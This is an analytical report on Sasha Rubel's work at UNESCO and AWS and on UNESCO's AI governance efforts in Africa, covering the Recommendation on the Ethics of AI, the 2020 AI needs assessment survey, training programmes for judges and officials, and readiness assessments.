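# Sasha Rubel on AI capacity building and policy in Africa and the Global South

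## Rubel's work at UNESCO and Amazon Web Services

Sasha Rubel heads AI policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. Until October 2021 she worked for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, with postings in Addis Ababa, Dakar and Paris. Her field is AI governance, which covers the principles, laws, institutions and procedures that shape how people develop and use AI.

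Rubel's views on Africa are of interest mostly because she has argued for inclusion in AI first at UNESCO, a UN agency, and then at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a company that rents out compute, the processors and data centres needed to train and run AI systems. UNESCO answers to its Member States, which can ask it for support. Many of them are in the Global South, a term used loosely for the countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and developing Asia. AWS earns money when governments and companies run AI on its machines, so her argument for wider access now has a commercial side that it did not have when she made it at UNESCO. There is good reason to keep track of when she made each statement, though her employer's commercial interest is no reason to dismiss the argument.

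Three questions connect Rubel's work to Africa. The first is whether governments have the people and procedures to make AI policy. UN staff use the term "capacity building" for giving people and institutions the knowledge, staff and procedures they need to do a task. The second is whether people can get access to the technology, given the digital divide, which is unequal access to connections, devices, skills, data or computing power between or within countries. The third is whether Africans have a say in the rules for AI.

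### From heritage projects to AI policy

The European Network for Women in Leadership's *Sasha Rubel*, a member profile from her UNESCO years, gives the fullest dated account of her career. After the École normale supérieure in Paris and doctoral research in anthropology, she worked for several years in West Africa. In 2009 she joined the Culture Sector, one of UNESCO's main departments, where she worked on digital tools for preserving cultural heritage. Two years later she moved to the Communication and Information Sector and helped its head develop strategies on freedom of expression and access to information.

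From 2013, Rubel worked in Addis Ababa as UNESCO's liaison with the African Union and the UN Economic Commission for Africa. From 2015, she was regional adviser for communication and information in Dakar, promoting new technology for development and counter-terrorism in the Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara. In spring 2018, she returned to Paris to coordinate UNESCO's work on digital transformation, internet governance and AI.

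Rubel spent about five years in Africa for UNESCO, and neither post's description mentions AI. In those years she worked on digital transformation and innovation, access to information and freedom of expression, according to NIC.br's *Sasha Rubel*, a speaker biography from a Brazilian internet body. She worked on AI afterwards, from UNESCO's headquarters. UNESCO was itself fairly new to the subject. In December 2018 it held a forum on AI in Benguerir, Morocco, with more than 200 people from the digital field, according to Africanews' *UNESCO aims to strengthen deep learning in Africa* (2018).

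Her biographies differ on how long she led that work. According to the OECD's *Sasha Rubel*, she coordinated UNESCO's work on AI, digital transformation and internet governance from 2018 to October 2021. Concordia's *Sasha Rubel* (2023), current as of September 2023, gives the same dates. According to *Sasha Rubel* from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, she "led UNESCO's work on AI and digital innovation for over 12 years". London Tech Week's *Sasha Rubel* repeats this claim. RAISE Summit's *Sasha Rubel* describes her only as working "at UNESCO on AI and digital innovation".

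By these dates, Rubel worked at UNESCO for about twelve years, from 2009 to October 2021, but led AI work there for only roughly three and a half. In 2009 she was a new recruit in a different sector and was not leading UNESCO's work, even if "digital innovation" is read broadly enough to include the heritage projects of that year. The phrase probably combines the length of her whole UNESCO career with a description of her last job there.

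In a May interview with Deslandes (2026), *From UNESCO to AWS*, Rubel mentioned "nearly 15 years working with the UN". UNESCO accounts for about twelve of those years. The rest could be UN work in West Africa before 2009, but no biography gives an employer for that period.

"Coordinated" is a safer verb than "led" for Rubel's AI work at UNESCO. In July 2020 she was a programme specialist for digital innovation and transformation, a post below section chief, according to Auge (2020), *Meet Sasha Rubel*, an interview for Martin Luther University Halle-Wittenberg. Wachholz and Sibal's *UNESCO’s AI Initiatives*, a set of slides from around the time she left, lists Cédric Wachholz as chief of the Digital Innovation and Transformation section and Prateek Sibal as a programme specialist. According to the OECD's *Prateek Sibal*, he coordinates the AI work of the Communication and Information Sector,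 whereas NIC.br credited Rubel with coordinating that of the whole organisation. The wider wording may be fair, since she spoke for UNESCO on AI in public, but other sectors had AI programmes of their own.

Descriptions of her doctoral research also vary. The OECD describes it as research on the anthropology of new technologies and digital transformation, and the IAPP as research on responsible AI and the social impact of new technologies. Rubel told Deslandes that it was about responsible AI in indigenous communities. All three could describe the same project, but it is not a reliable basis for dating the start of her work on AI policy.

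At AWS she began as public policy lead for AI and machine learning. She was the company's head of AI policy when Robinson (2026) interviewed her for *Q&A* in October 2026. According to AI Magazine's *The AI Interview* (2026), she advises governments on regulation, helps organisations plan for responsible AI and leads two flagship initiatives. Her job title includes Africa, but both initiatives focus on Europe. One promotes European companies that use AI for a social purpose, and the other is an annual survey of businesses and citizens in 17 European countries.

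### What UNESCO can and cannot do

Japan's education ministry, MEXT, lists five functions of UNESCO: laboratory of ideas, clearing house, standard-setter, capacity-builder in Member States and catalyst for international cooperation. For AI, this means staff publish research, draft standards for governments to adopt, advise ministries and train officials. They also convene multistakeholder meetings, which involve governments, companies, researchers and civil society in a decision. Sometimes they start with a needs assessment, a study of what a group lacks that helps direct support, as they did with the 2020 survey of 32 African countries.

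Nothing on the list involves paying for infrastructure. UNESCO can help a ministry write a plan for a data centre, but the ministry must find the money for the data centre elsewhere. Even UNESCO's own meetings can depend on donors. When government experts met online in 2021 to negotiate UNESCO's main text on AI, the Netherlands and Kuwait helped fund the first session and Japan helped fund the second, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021).

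UNESCO also cannot make a government follow its advice on AI. In 2021, the experts argued about this when they discussed a proposed method for assessing how ready a country is for AI. Russia wanted such assessments to be available only on request, and objected that evaluating states was not UNESCO's job. Many other states replied that UNESCO does set standards, build capacity and develop methods. They added that the text already said "interested Member States", which they took as proof that UNESCO would work only with countries that wanted it to. UNESCO therefore cannot work with a government that has weak AI policy and no interest in improving it.

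Iran asked for language against "unilateral coercive measures", a diplomatic term for sanctions, arguing that they hold back AI in the countries subject to them. Most states refused because they considered sanctions a matter of international law and security, outside UNESCO's mandate.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that then had 47 member states, was working towards stronger rules on AI. At a panel Rubel moderated in November 2020, its representative Jan Kleijssen said he hoped for a treaty, which would make governments' commitments legally binding. His remarks are in the Internet Governance Forum's transcript, *Strengthening Implementation Capacities for AI Ethics* (2020).

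Africa is one of UNESCO's two global priorities, alongside gender equality, under a policy called "Priority Africa". The current strategy runs from 2022 to 2029 and came out of consultations with Member States, headquarters and the African field offices, according to the UNESCO Chair on Physical Activity and Health in Educational Settings' *Africa is a global priority for UNESCO*. UNESCO's sectors carry it out through five flagship programmes. The fourth is on new technologies for sustainable development and includes the ethics text discussed below, according to the American University of Paris' *UNESCO Working Session*.

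That strategy began after Rubel had left, so an evaluation of its predecessor, held by the United Nations Evaluation Group (2021), is a better guide to the conditions in which she worked. UNESCO had defined its flagship programmes so broadly that staff struggled to turn them into specific activities. The sectors often reported results in Africa only as their own, which made the strategy's achievements harder to see and measure, and the strategy attracted less funding. Although Africa had a larger share of UNESCO's staff than any other region, its field offices lacked the people and money to carry out the strategy. A ministry in Dakar or Addis Ababa could not assume that Africa's status as a priority came with a budget.

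### The Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is UNESCO's main AI standard. The General Conference, the assembly of all Member States, adopted it on 23 November 2021. It has four values, ten principles and eleven areas of policy action, including ethical impact assessment, data policy, labour and health. Member States apply it "on a voluntary basis". The 2020 draft did not include those words. Russia proposed them during the negotiations, and the others agreed, though several thought the point was already obvious.

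UNESCO's General Conference ordered the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2019. In March 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions, who wrote a first version in about six weeks. The introduction to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) records that a public consultation that summer drew more than 50,000 comments through an online questionnaire, regional meetings and citizens' workshops. Governments then negotiated the text, with experts from 102 Member States meeting in April and June 2021 and more than 40 hours of consultations in between on over 300 amendments.

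African influence is visible in parts of the result. In the Rapporteur's report, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia traces the paragraph on living in peaceful and interconnected societies to Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. The United Kingdom had asked where the idea came from. Sally Radwan, an adviser to Egypt's minister for AI and one of the 24 experts, told Rubel's panel that an African Union working group had discussed possible common positions, which she and others then used in the UNESCO talks. She called this experimental and informal. The approach was attractive because six regional positions are easier to reconcile than 193 national ones.

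Radwan also gave the best explanation of why a global text needs a readiness assessment. A target of teaching 1% of the population about AI would mean around 50,000 people in Finland, nearly all of whom finished secondary school. In Egypt it would mean about a million people, in a country where by official figures some 70% could read, and the money might have to come out of basic education. A single target makes little sense for both countries, so the experts proposed a tool to assess each country's starting point.

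The wording on access grew stronger between the 2020 draft and the adopted text. The draft preamble said that "no one should be left behind", while the final one says "no country and no one" and adds "fair access to AI technologies" as one way to prevent this. Both versions state that low- and middle-income countries "have their own capacity but have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate". The wording on AI strategies became milder. The draft warned against strategies guided only by national and commercial interests, and the adopted text instead expresses a wish that ethical principles guide them.

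Rubel was at UNESCO throughout the drafting and the negotiations that ended in June 2021, but had left by the time of the adoption in November. Another department, the Social and Human Sciences Sector, was responsible for the work. Its head and its bioethics section supported the 24 experts, and the same head and her team supported the government negotiators. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Gabriela Ramos* credits Ramos, as UNESCO's Assistant Director-General, with spearheading the adoption. In the division of labour that Wachholz and Sibal presented, Rubel's sector handled AI policy making, human rights and digital skills, while Social and Human Sciences handled standard-setting.

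The November 2020 panel shows Rubel's part in the draft most clearly. The panel was about how to put ethical principles into practice, and she opened by asking "what kind of human and institutional capacities are needed". She handed over to a colleague, Dafna Feinholz, to discuss the draft itself, and afterwards thanked Feinholz and her team for their cooperation. Karine Perset of the OECD congratulated both women on the work so far, so outside partners saw Rubel as involved. She seems to have contributed from a neighbouring department, focusing on partners and on what governments would need to apply the finished text.

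In 2026 Rubel told Deslandes that she had led initiatives on responsible AI at the UN, "including developing recommendations on AI ethics". The record supports this if she meant that she took part in a large process involving several departments. She did not claim to have drafted the Recommendation or run the negotiations, and the record would not support such a claim.

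## The 2020 survey of what African governments needed

In spring 2020, while the 24 experts were writing the first version of the Recommendation, UNESCO was asking African governments what they lacked to make AI policy themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Needs Assessment Survey in Africa* (Sibal and Neupane, 2021) reported the answers of 32 countries. Prateek Sibal and Bhanu Neupane worked in the Communication and Information Sector, as Rubel did, and they thank her as one of 21 people who gave feedback on the survey and the report. The acknowledgements mention no other contribution from her, so it would be wrong to call it her survey. It is relevant to her work because it partly answers the question she opened her November 2020 panel with, about the human and institutional capacities that governments needed.

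### Design and response

Sibal and Neupane based the questionnaire on an earlier UNESCO report about AI and on the discussions at the Benguerir forum. In November 2019 they asked a task team of more than 60 UNESCO specialists to comment on a draft. The final version had 34 questions, which collected 91 data points on awareness of AI, national priorities, staff and institutions, existing laws, and partnerships. The International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public funder, helped pay for the work.

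UNESCO put the survey form online in English and French on 5 March 2020. It sent the form to the National Commissions, the bodies that link each government with UNESCO, which were supposed to find the right officials to answer it. After the pandemic began, UNESCO moved the deadline from 5 April to 30 June, and 13 of its field offices in Africa followed up to get replies.

By the end of June UNESCO had received 121 responses, but only 48 were complete. These came from 32 countries, some of which sent more than one. The published list of respondents adds up to 46, and the report gives no reason for the difference. Sibal and Neupane counted one form per country. Where a country had sent several, they used the one from the ministry in charge of information and communication technology (ICT), or from the only government body that had replied.

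About 59% of Africa's 54 countries took part. Kenya, South Africa, Morocco, Tunisia, Ethiopia and Mauritius are missing, and several of those had more AI activity than most of the countries that replied. Follow-up requests had limited success, and seven of the 13 countries that host the field offices involved never sent a complete form.

### What the countries reported

AI was a priority in the national development plans of 21 of the 32 countries. Twenty-two said they had a legal framework for protecting personal data, but only nine had legal protection against algorithmic bias, meaning software decisions that treat some groups unfairly. Sibal and Neupane did not check whether the data protection laws covered AI, and they warn that the laws may need updating for it.

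More countries reported a shortage of staff than a lack of laws. Twenty-six said they had a significant shortage of staff to deal with the ethics of AI. Nineteen had no legal framework for the problems AI raises and too few people to handle them, and 23 had neither the money nor the staff to develop technical standards. Sixteen had no datasets for training AI systems and lacked the people to build any. A respondent from Sudan wrote that universities there taught and researched AI, but with "very little impact on government, organization and society".

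The survey also asked whether each branch of government had taken any steps to build its people's knowledge of AI, and what support it wanted.

| Branch | Had taken steps | Wanted training | Wanted to exchange knowledge | Wanted help developing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | 5 | 25 | 22 | 22 |
| Legislature | 1 | 29 | 24 | 24 |
| Judiciary | 2 | 29 | 25 | 23 |

The steps could be modest. Uganda's respondent mentioned workshops for government IT officers, while Egypt's described courses for technical staff, business experts and leaders.

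The lists of countries in the report's notes show that no country that had taken steps for a branch asked for support for that branch. For example, none of the five governments that had started training their own officials is among the 25 that wanted such training. This suggests that the online form showed the question about support only to those who had answered "no". If so, nearly every government that saw the question said yes (25 of 27, 29 of 31 and 29 of 30). The survey would also not show whether Egypt and Rwanda, which had started training their officials, wanted help to continue.

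All 32 countries asked UNESCO for capacity building, 27 for help finding partners, 26 for policy advice, 21 for help with standards and 17 for support on gender equality.

### Who filled in the forms

The National Commissions did not always find someone who made AI policy. In about ten countries the counted answers came from the ministry or department for ICT or telecommunications. In Benin, Comoros, Eswatini and Rwanda they came from a university. Eswatini's came from the university's department of journalism and mass communication. A journalism lecturer is poorly placed to report what parliament or the courts have done about AI, though the respondents may still have been well informed.

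Equatorial Guinea's response shows how much this can distort a small count. Its form came from the ministry for culture, tourism and the arts. It was the only country to report that its legislature had taken steps on AI, so without its form that count would be zero. It was also one of two countries to report steps by the judiciary, and one of six to report no staff gap on ethics. By elimination from the country lists, it was the only one with sustained links between its own AI researchers and those abroad. Egypt's ICT ministry, which was running a national AI council, did report a staff gap on ethics. It seems likelier that Equatorial Guinea's respondent knew less about the subject or read the questions generously than that the country was ahead of Egypt.

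The number of AI strategies is the easiest survey result to check independently, and it does not match outside counts. Thirteen countries reported that they had launched one. But the 2020 index from Oxford Insights, a consultancy that ranks governments on their readiness for AI, listed Mauritius as the only country in sub-Saharan Africa with a published strategy, according to Connecting Africa's *Mauritius, Egypt and SA are Africa's most AI ready*. A year later the continent had two, in Mauritius and Egypt, according to TechCabal's *Are African governments ready for Artificial Intelligence?*. Mauritius did not answer UNESCO's survey, so Egypt is the only country that could be in both counts, and TechCabal says Egypt launched its strategy in mid-2021, a year after the survey closed.

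Later records support the same conclusion. Hankins (2024), in *Government AI Readiness Index 2023*, described the new strategies of Rwanda, Senegal and Benin as the first in mainland sub-Saharan Africa. OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which lists strategies up to April 2026, dates Egypt's to 2020, and this is more consistent with the survey. Of the other twelve countries, it lists Ghana and Senegal as adopting a strategy in 2023 and Zambia in 2024, and it lists Zimbabwe twice, under 2023 and 2026. Uganda was still working on its strategy, and the remaining seven countries do not appear.

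Loose definitions probably explain much of the gap. Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe are among the thirteen, though they told UNESCO they were still working on their strategies. Congo, also included, had a general digital plan called Vision Congo Digital 2025. Nigeria had a detailed policy for its digital economy but reported no AI strategy, so its respondent must have read the question more strictly. The figure combines drafts and broader digital plans with at most one finished AI strategy, so it is better read as a count of governments that had some plan touching on AI.

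Sibal and Neupane also write that 28 of the 32 governments had taken or were considering measures to streamline their internal handling of AI. Their own breakdown shows less activity. In 14 countries, a specialised agency was working on particular areas without coordination across ministries. In another 14, the government had started neither discussions nor concrete action. Egypt and Cameroon had held several conferences and workshops across ministries. The breakdown leaves two countries unaccounted for.

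The answer options may explain the 28. One of them, "Evolving", meant that a government had not started any discussions or action but was interested in doing so. If the authors counted that interest as "considering", the two groups of 14 add up to 28, but that total leaves out Egypt and Cameroon, which gave the highest answer. Even that answer required only conferences and workshops. A plainer summary is that 16 governments had done something and 14 had not begun.

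Sibal and Neupane state two limitations. Respondents came from such a range of ministries and other bodies that some may not have known enough to answer every question with authority. Only 32 countries replied, so the results do not give a complete picture of needs across Africa. These limitations appear in an annex near the end, while the executive summary reports the counts without mentioning them.

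### When the body offering help asks who wants it

A harder problem is that the survey did not clearly measure need. UNESCO listed services it provides and asked governments whether they wanted them. Governments gave up nothing by saying yes, and they did not have to choose between, say, training judges and training teachers on a fixed budget. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Lesotho and Sierra Leone, the National Commission for UNESCO filled in the form, so UNESCO's own partner was deciding whether the country wanted UNESCO's support. All 32 countries requested support, which is close to what one would expect under these conditions whatever their needs were.

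The form listed 13 priority areas for countries to rate by urgency and importance. None of them was electricity, internet connections or compute, which UNESCO does not pay for. A government whose main obstacle was the price of broadband could not rate it in that list, though it could write in priorities of its own.

The best defence of the survey is that Sibal and Neupane wanted to guide UNESCO's programme, not to measure need as an economist might or to rank countries. They present totals, decline to compare states, and propose detailed talks with each country as the next step. Asking governments first, even with a flawed form, is also better than guessing, and it addressed a real fault. Sibal and Neupane quote the UN Secretary-General's complaint that digital capacity building "has been supply-driven as opposed to needs-based", which means that donors hand out the training they happen to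 have.

This defence works for the results where countries gave different answers. Twenty-two countries rated AI for economic growth both urgent and important, and 23 gave data protection the same rating. Only 12 gave it to the ethics of AI, the subject of the Recommendation, and only seven to measures against biased decisions by AI systems. Gender equality is also a UNESCO priority, but while 26 countries called gender bias in AI important, only 17 asked for help with it. If respondents had been telling UNESCO what it wanted to hear, ethics and gender should have ranked higher. A programme officer could infer that ministries would be more receptive to a course on data protection or start-ups than to one on ethics alone.

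The defence is much weaker for the unanimous request, which could not help UNESCO decide where to start. UNESCO could still use it to justify a programme, and did so in *Torchbearers of Digital Governance in Africa*, a background paper for the Internet Governance Forum. The paper opens with the 32 requests and describes a new framework of skills for civil servants as "driven by national demand".

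### The recommendations

Sibal and Neupane first recommend regional working groups on AI, led by Member States together with the African Union and Africa's regional economic communities, so that governments with the same problem can share solutions. They also suggest "triangular cooperation", in which a third country helps pass expertise from one partner to another. National help desks would give officials advice on digital policy. Sibal and Neupane also want citizens, companies, universities and civil society to help make the rules.

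The report then makes more specific proposals in nine areas. They include a toolkit for writing national AI policy, model laws on data protection, training for judges and journalists, open teaching materials, new master's and doctoral programmes, and public datasets. UNESCO was already preparing a course on AI for judges and supporting datasets in African languages before the report came out, so the survey confirmed part of its programme as well as shaping it.

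Almost every recommendation is addressed to intergovernmental organisations, development organisations and Member States together. None has a cost estimate or a single body responsible for carrying it out. For a ministry with few staff and little money, the list is a reasonable description of what to do, but little help in deciding what to do first. The help desks come closest to solving that problem, since a ministry could ask them for advice when it needed it.

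### Namibia's answer

The report was public by 4 February 2021, when IFACCA's *Artificial intelligence needs assessment survey in Africa* (2021) included its preface. In early March, UNESCO announced the official launch and a dialogue with African countries about the findings. Synapse's *UNESCO launches AI Needs Assessment Survey in Africa* (2021) reports that Sally Radwan, who had spoken on Rubel's panel four months earlier, said the African Union's working group on AI would discuss the survey at its next meeting. Neither that article nor India Education Diary's *UNESCO launches Artificial Intelligence Needs Assessment Survey in Africa* mentions Rubel.

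At the survey's launch, Namibia's ambassador to UNESCO, Albertus Aochamub, said that "there is no policy that governs AI in Namibia" apart from a telecommunications act, which he dated to 2007. Only 51% of the population had internet access, and he called providing affordable infrastructure to most people an urgent problem. The survey was about laws and skills, and the 13 priority areas did not include this kind of need.

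Namibia sent five responses to the survey, more than any other country, from three ministries and a university. The counted answers mostly match what Aochamub said. Namibia reported no national initiative to guide AI and did not list AI as a priority in its development plan. It had staff gaps on both law and ethics, and it wanted training for all three branches of government. Its answer on data protection fits less well. Namibia was among the 22 countries that reported a legal framework for data protection, but van der Walt wrote in *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready* that a 2025 UNESCO assessment of the country's readiness for AI still referred to a "draft Data Protection Bill". The respondent may have counted the draft, or scattered rules in other laws.

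Namibia took its next steps after Rubel had left UNESCO. According to Hankins, it hosted UNESCO's first forum on AI for southern Africa, which ministers from six other countries attended and which produced recommendations on capacity building, infrastructure and other topics. The education ministry, UNESCO and the National Commission on Research, Science and Technology then carried out the readiness assessment, which called for AI-specific regulation and a national institute for responsible AI. Gaiseb writes in *Namibia assesses AI readiness* that a national strategy and an advisory council were to follow.

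On 23 September 2026, Namibia's research commission opened a National Artificial Intelligence Institute organised around four gaps identified in the country's own assessment (Whitehead, 2026, *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps*). The link between findings and action is much clearer here than for the 2020 survey, which asked one institution per country to tick boxes and left the follow-up for later. Rules for officials have taken longer. In October 2026, more than five years after Aochamub spoke, the cabinet told the ICT ministry and the prime minister's office to write an internal policy on how civil servants use AI (Shiimi, 2026, *Govt AI policy in the works to guide civil servants*).

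## Training the people who make and apply AI policy

All 32 governments in UNESCO's survey asked for capacity building, but they could have meant different things by it. A person has capacity if they know enough to do the task, like a judge who knows how to question a video that AI may have generated. An institution has capacity if its staff and procedures make such checks routine. A procurement office, for example, might employ someone who can examine AI systems and forbid buying any system that hasn't been examined. A country has capacity if its laws and budget let people and institutions act. For example, it might have a data protection law and give a regulator enough money to enforce it.

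Suppose every official in a health ministry has passed a good course on AI, but the country has no AI law, little health data and no money for the work. A company offers the ministry a system that decides which patients to send to hospital. The officials would know to ask whether it works as well for rural patients as for urban ones, but no law would oblige the company to answer. They would also lack the local data to test the system themselves and the money to hire someone else to test it. Training would still be useful by itself, because the officials could turn the offer down, bargain for better terms or start drafting the missing law, which requires some knowledge of AI. But the ministry could not fully govern AI, and it would lose most of what it had gained if its trained officials left for better-paid jobs.

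### Courses for judges and officials

UNESCO had already been training judges on freedom of expression since 2013, including in Africa, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Oxford University Conclude Online Course for Judicial Actors on Free Expression*. In January 2019, it opened a five-week course in French with the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, Media Rights Agenda reported.

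UNESCO offered its first course on AI and the rule of law in the same online format, in seven languages, with six modules on subjects such as online courts, biased algorithms and human rights. The course was introductory and didn't cover how AI might change the substance of the law. In 2026 UNESCO and the University of Oxford launched another free course for judges, with about 18 hours of material. It deals more directly with court work, and judges practise deciding whether to admit AI-generated evidence and how far to rely on software that recommends a decision, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Faculty of Law co-creates new online course on AI*.

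UNESCO started its work on training civil servants with a list of skills, the AI and Digital Transformation Competency Framework. A working group that UNESCO and Nokia co-chaired produced the underlying report. The framework's three parts cover planning and design, the use and governance of data, and management. The skills in the second part include checking whether a digital project complies with human rights law and drafting rules for new technology. UNESCO advises governments to begin with a national AI strategy and then plan training in particular skills, which is hard for a country that lacks the people to write a strategy.

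UNESCO and Oxford turned the framework into a free 12-hour course for officials, which opened on 10 November 2025. It requires no technical background and covers ethics, data governance and the design of public services, with practice using generative AI tools. According to Tränkner's *Equpping policymakers for the AI-Era* (2025), the course was available at launch only in English and Spanish, with French, Portuguese and Arabic to follow. Officials who work in French or Portuguese, such as those in Dakar or Maputo, therefore had to wait or study in a foreign language.

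Kenya has the most ambitious plan for using it. UNESCO and the Kenya School of Government, which trains civil servants, aim to reach 20,000 officials by 2027, according to the Joint SDG Fund's *Global Training in Kenya Strengthens Public Sector Leadership for AI* (2026). In May 2026, UNESCO and the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, brought 30 people from 20 countries to Nairobi for four days of training. In July, the two agencies launched a joint programme for the public sector. The ITU (2026) hopes the programme will produce a shared curriculum, prepare national institutes to teach it, and have officials work on real policy problems from their own countries.

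UNESCO also takes a train-the-trainer approach with African courts. At a workshop in Maputo, 31 members of the African Network of Judicial Trainers, including supreme court justices, committed to adapting UNESCO's materials for their national curricula, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO and African network advance AI in justice*. If they do, new judges could learn about AI in their ordinary training instead of having to find an online course themselves.

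Of these programmes, only the free-expression courses were certainly running before Rubel left UNESCO in October 2021. UNESCO was preparing its first AI course for judges by early that year. It is unclear whether work on the competency framework had begun before she left. The framework came out of her old sector, so she may have had some part in early discussions, but she is not one of its four named authors, and no source on the courses mentions her. The Oxford courses and the ITU programme came years later.

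### How a readiness assessment works

UNESCO uses its Readiness Assessment Methodology to examine institutions and laws, which courses for individuals don't cover. The Recommendation on the Ethics of AI called for UNESCO to develop the method. UNESCO published it in December 2022, after Rubel had left, and no source credits her with helping to design it.

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) is a long questionnaire with five dimensions.

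| Dimension | Example of what it asks |
|---|---|
| Legal | Can regulators or courts demand information about how an AI system works? |
| Social and cultural | Are there data to train AI in all the country's official languages? |
| Scientific and educational | How many AI researchers are there per head of population? |
| Economic | Do companies mostly buy AI services at home or import them? |
| Technical and infrastructural | How far away is the nearest data centre? |

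The guide describes the process in seven steps, which UNESCO's field offices can adapt to the country and the budget:

1. UNESCO picks a country after consulting its field offices and headquarters, or because the government has asked.
2. It secures support from senior politicians and sets up a national team from ministries, universities, companies and civil society.
3. It may hire a local consultant or organisation to coordinate the team and put the answers together.
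4. A launch event brings in political leaders. UNESCO trains the team in the method, and they agree on a timetable.
5. Halfway through, the team can meet to look for missing information. Senior officials may have to help if a ministry will not release data.
6. The team presents a draft report to a wider group and collects comments.
7. UNESCO publishes the report with a roadmap, which names the institutions the country should build or strengthen. The government can ask for another assessment later to see what has changed.

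This questionnaire is much better than the 2020 survey. A whole team answers it, and the questions also cover electricity, internet connections and data centres. The team also reports whether anyone has checked that a law works, so a country cannot score well just by passing one.

The questionnaire is weaker on the civil service itself. It includes a general question about which ministries are responsible for AI and who works in their teams. The section on public sector capacity asks only whether the government has a digital skills programme and whether new employees must take it. Elsewhere, the questionnaire asks for the number of "Kaggle grandmasters" (top performers on a data science competition website) per head, but the number of officials able to review an AI contract would be more useful to a ministry.

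Kenya was among the first African countries to publish its results. A minister launched the report at a forum in Nairobi in June 2024, according to *Kenya Hosts The Eastern Africa Sub-Regional Forum for Artificial Intelligence*, by Kenya's delegation to UNESCO. In evidence to a UN commission, UNESCO (2025) said the assessment found that 17% of people in rural areas had internet connections, compared with 44% in towns and cities, and that most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi. Training officials cannot fix either problem, since an agricultural officer who has learned to register farmers online still needs a connection where the farmers are.

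The findings at least reached the people writing policy. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya AI Strategy 2025–2030* (2025) has a section on the readiness assessment, but the section's presence does not show which decisions the assessment changed.

Other countries had different problems. UNESCO reported that only 15% of people in South Africa had basic computer skills, against a global average of about 44%. In Senegal, farming tools trained on data from French-speaking urban areas worked badly in the countryside and in local languages. These findings suggest that South Africa needs basic digital education and Senegal needs to collect better data, so the same course on AI governance would do little for either country.

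Amugongo (2025) argued in *AI is more than a readiness assessment report* that Namibia's assessment offered little that was new. A national task force had already called for an AI institute, better digital skills and stronger infrastructure. The criticism is fair, but the repetition may have helped, since Namibia opened its institute about a year after the assessment came out. In February 2026, the International Science Council (2026) still described the national strategy as forthcoming.

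### Numbers trained and decisions changed

Figures for how many people have taken a course are easier to find than evidence of whether it made any difference, and even those figures can be poor. Apeejay News' *UNESCO's AI & the Rule of Law Toolkit* reports that about 8,000 people worldwide have taken part in UNESCO's AI training for the justice sector, but this figure is second-hand and does not show how many were in Africa.

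The nearest thing to evidence that training changed people's work comes from Kenya. In the Joint SDG Fund's *Kenya Accelerates Governance-Led AI Transformation* (2026), published four months after the Oxford course for officials opened, five participants describe what they now do differently. A financial auditor at the roads board says she is strengthening digital risk assessments and checks on data quality. A county official in Kitui says he has added risk management to audits of computer systems. These claims are specific enough to check against the audit files. But the fund helped pay for the training and published only favourable accounts, and two of the five participants teach for a living and do not make or apply government policy. These accounts are far too little evidence for the fund's conclusion that "a clear shift is emerging" across the public sector.

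There appears to be no published evaluation of whether judges or officials made different decisions after UNESCO's AI training. The closest is a review of UNESCO as a whole by MOPAN (2025), a network of mostly donor governments that assesses international organisations. UNESCO reported meeting almost all its targets for outputs, such as courses held or guides published, but outcomes, meaning what people or institutions did differently as a result, were "not consistently measured". MOPAN found that some projects had no plan linking outputs to outcomes, and that UNESCO's regular budget paid for no dedicated monitoring and evaluation staff in its field offices, though it rated UNESCO's results satisfactory overall. The review did not test the AI courses, but its findings make the lack of an evaluation less surprising.

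Measuring this is difficult, though trainers of judges have methods for it. The European Commission's *Medium- to long-term evaluation of judicial training* describes a 2023 handbook based on the Kirkpatrick model, in which evaluators separately assess whether people liked a course, what they learned, whether they behaved differently at work and what resulted. UNITAR, a UN training institute, has published an independent evaluation of the effectiveness and likely impact of a project to strengthen Mali's courts. For AI, UNESCO could compare rulings on AI-generated evidence by judges who had taken its course with rulings by judges who had not. It would have to allow for the likelihood that judges who sign up are already more interested in the subject.

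### Outside frameworks and African organisations

Even when training works, international organisations may spread their own frameworks through it while leaving national institutions as weak as before. UNESCO's documents give some support to this worry. The first question in the readiness assessment is whether the government plans to implement UNESCO's Recommendation, and the guide defines capacity partly as the ability to assess AI systems in line with it. A country with a different but sensible approach to AI ethics could look less ready than it is. When launching the joint programme, ITU preferred "a globally coherent framework" to a "patchwork of national approaches", though it also asked governments to share their local circumstances so that the framework would reflect them.

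An earlier evaluation published by UNESCO (2017) made a related criticism, finding the organisation's capacity building in bioethics and the ethics of science relevant but "not sufficiently demand-driven". The part of UNESCO responsible for that work later handled the Recommendation and the readiness assessments.

African governments' requests for help are only modest evidence that they wanted these particular programmes. The governments in the survey unanimously asked for help, but asking committed them to nothing. The seven steps also allow UNESCO to choose a country that has not asked for an assessment, as long as UNESCO can win political support there.

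A stronger reply is that Africans now do much of the assessment work. UNESCO appointed the African Observatory on Responsible AI, run by the Global Center on AI Governance, based in South Africa, to lead assessments in nine countries: Botswana, Kenya, Malawi, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Rwanda, South Africa and Zimbabwe. Four were complete by the time of the center's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Saida Belouali, a professor at Mohammed First University, was the lead expert in Morocco, according to IndiaAI's *UNESCO's AI Ethics*.

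Besides passing on UNESCO's material, the Center teaches courses of its own design that start from African conditions, including the continent's history of inequality. It ran a 12-week course on AI ethics and policy for 20 people with the University of Cape Town, and a one-week course on AI and human rights for 50 people from 20 African countries with the University of Pretoria. It has since added a third South African university as a partner and a free online course with more than 1,000 registrants, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026).

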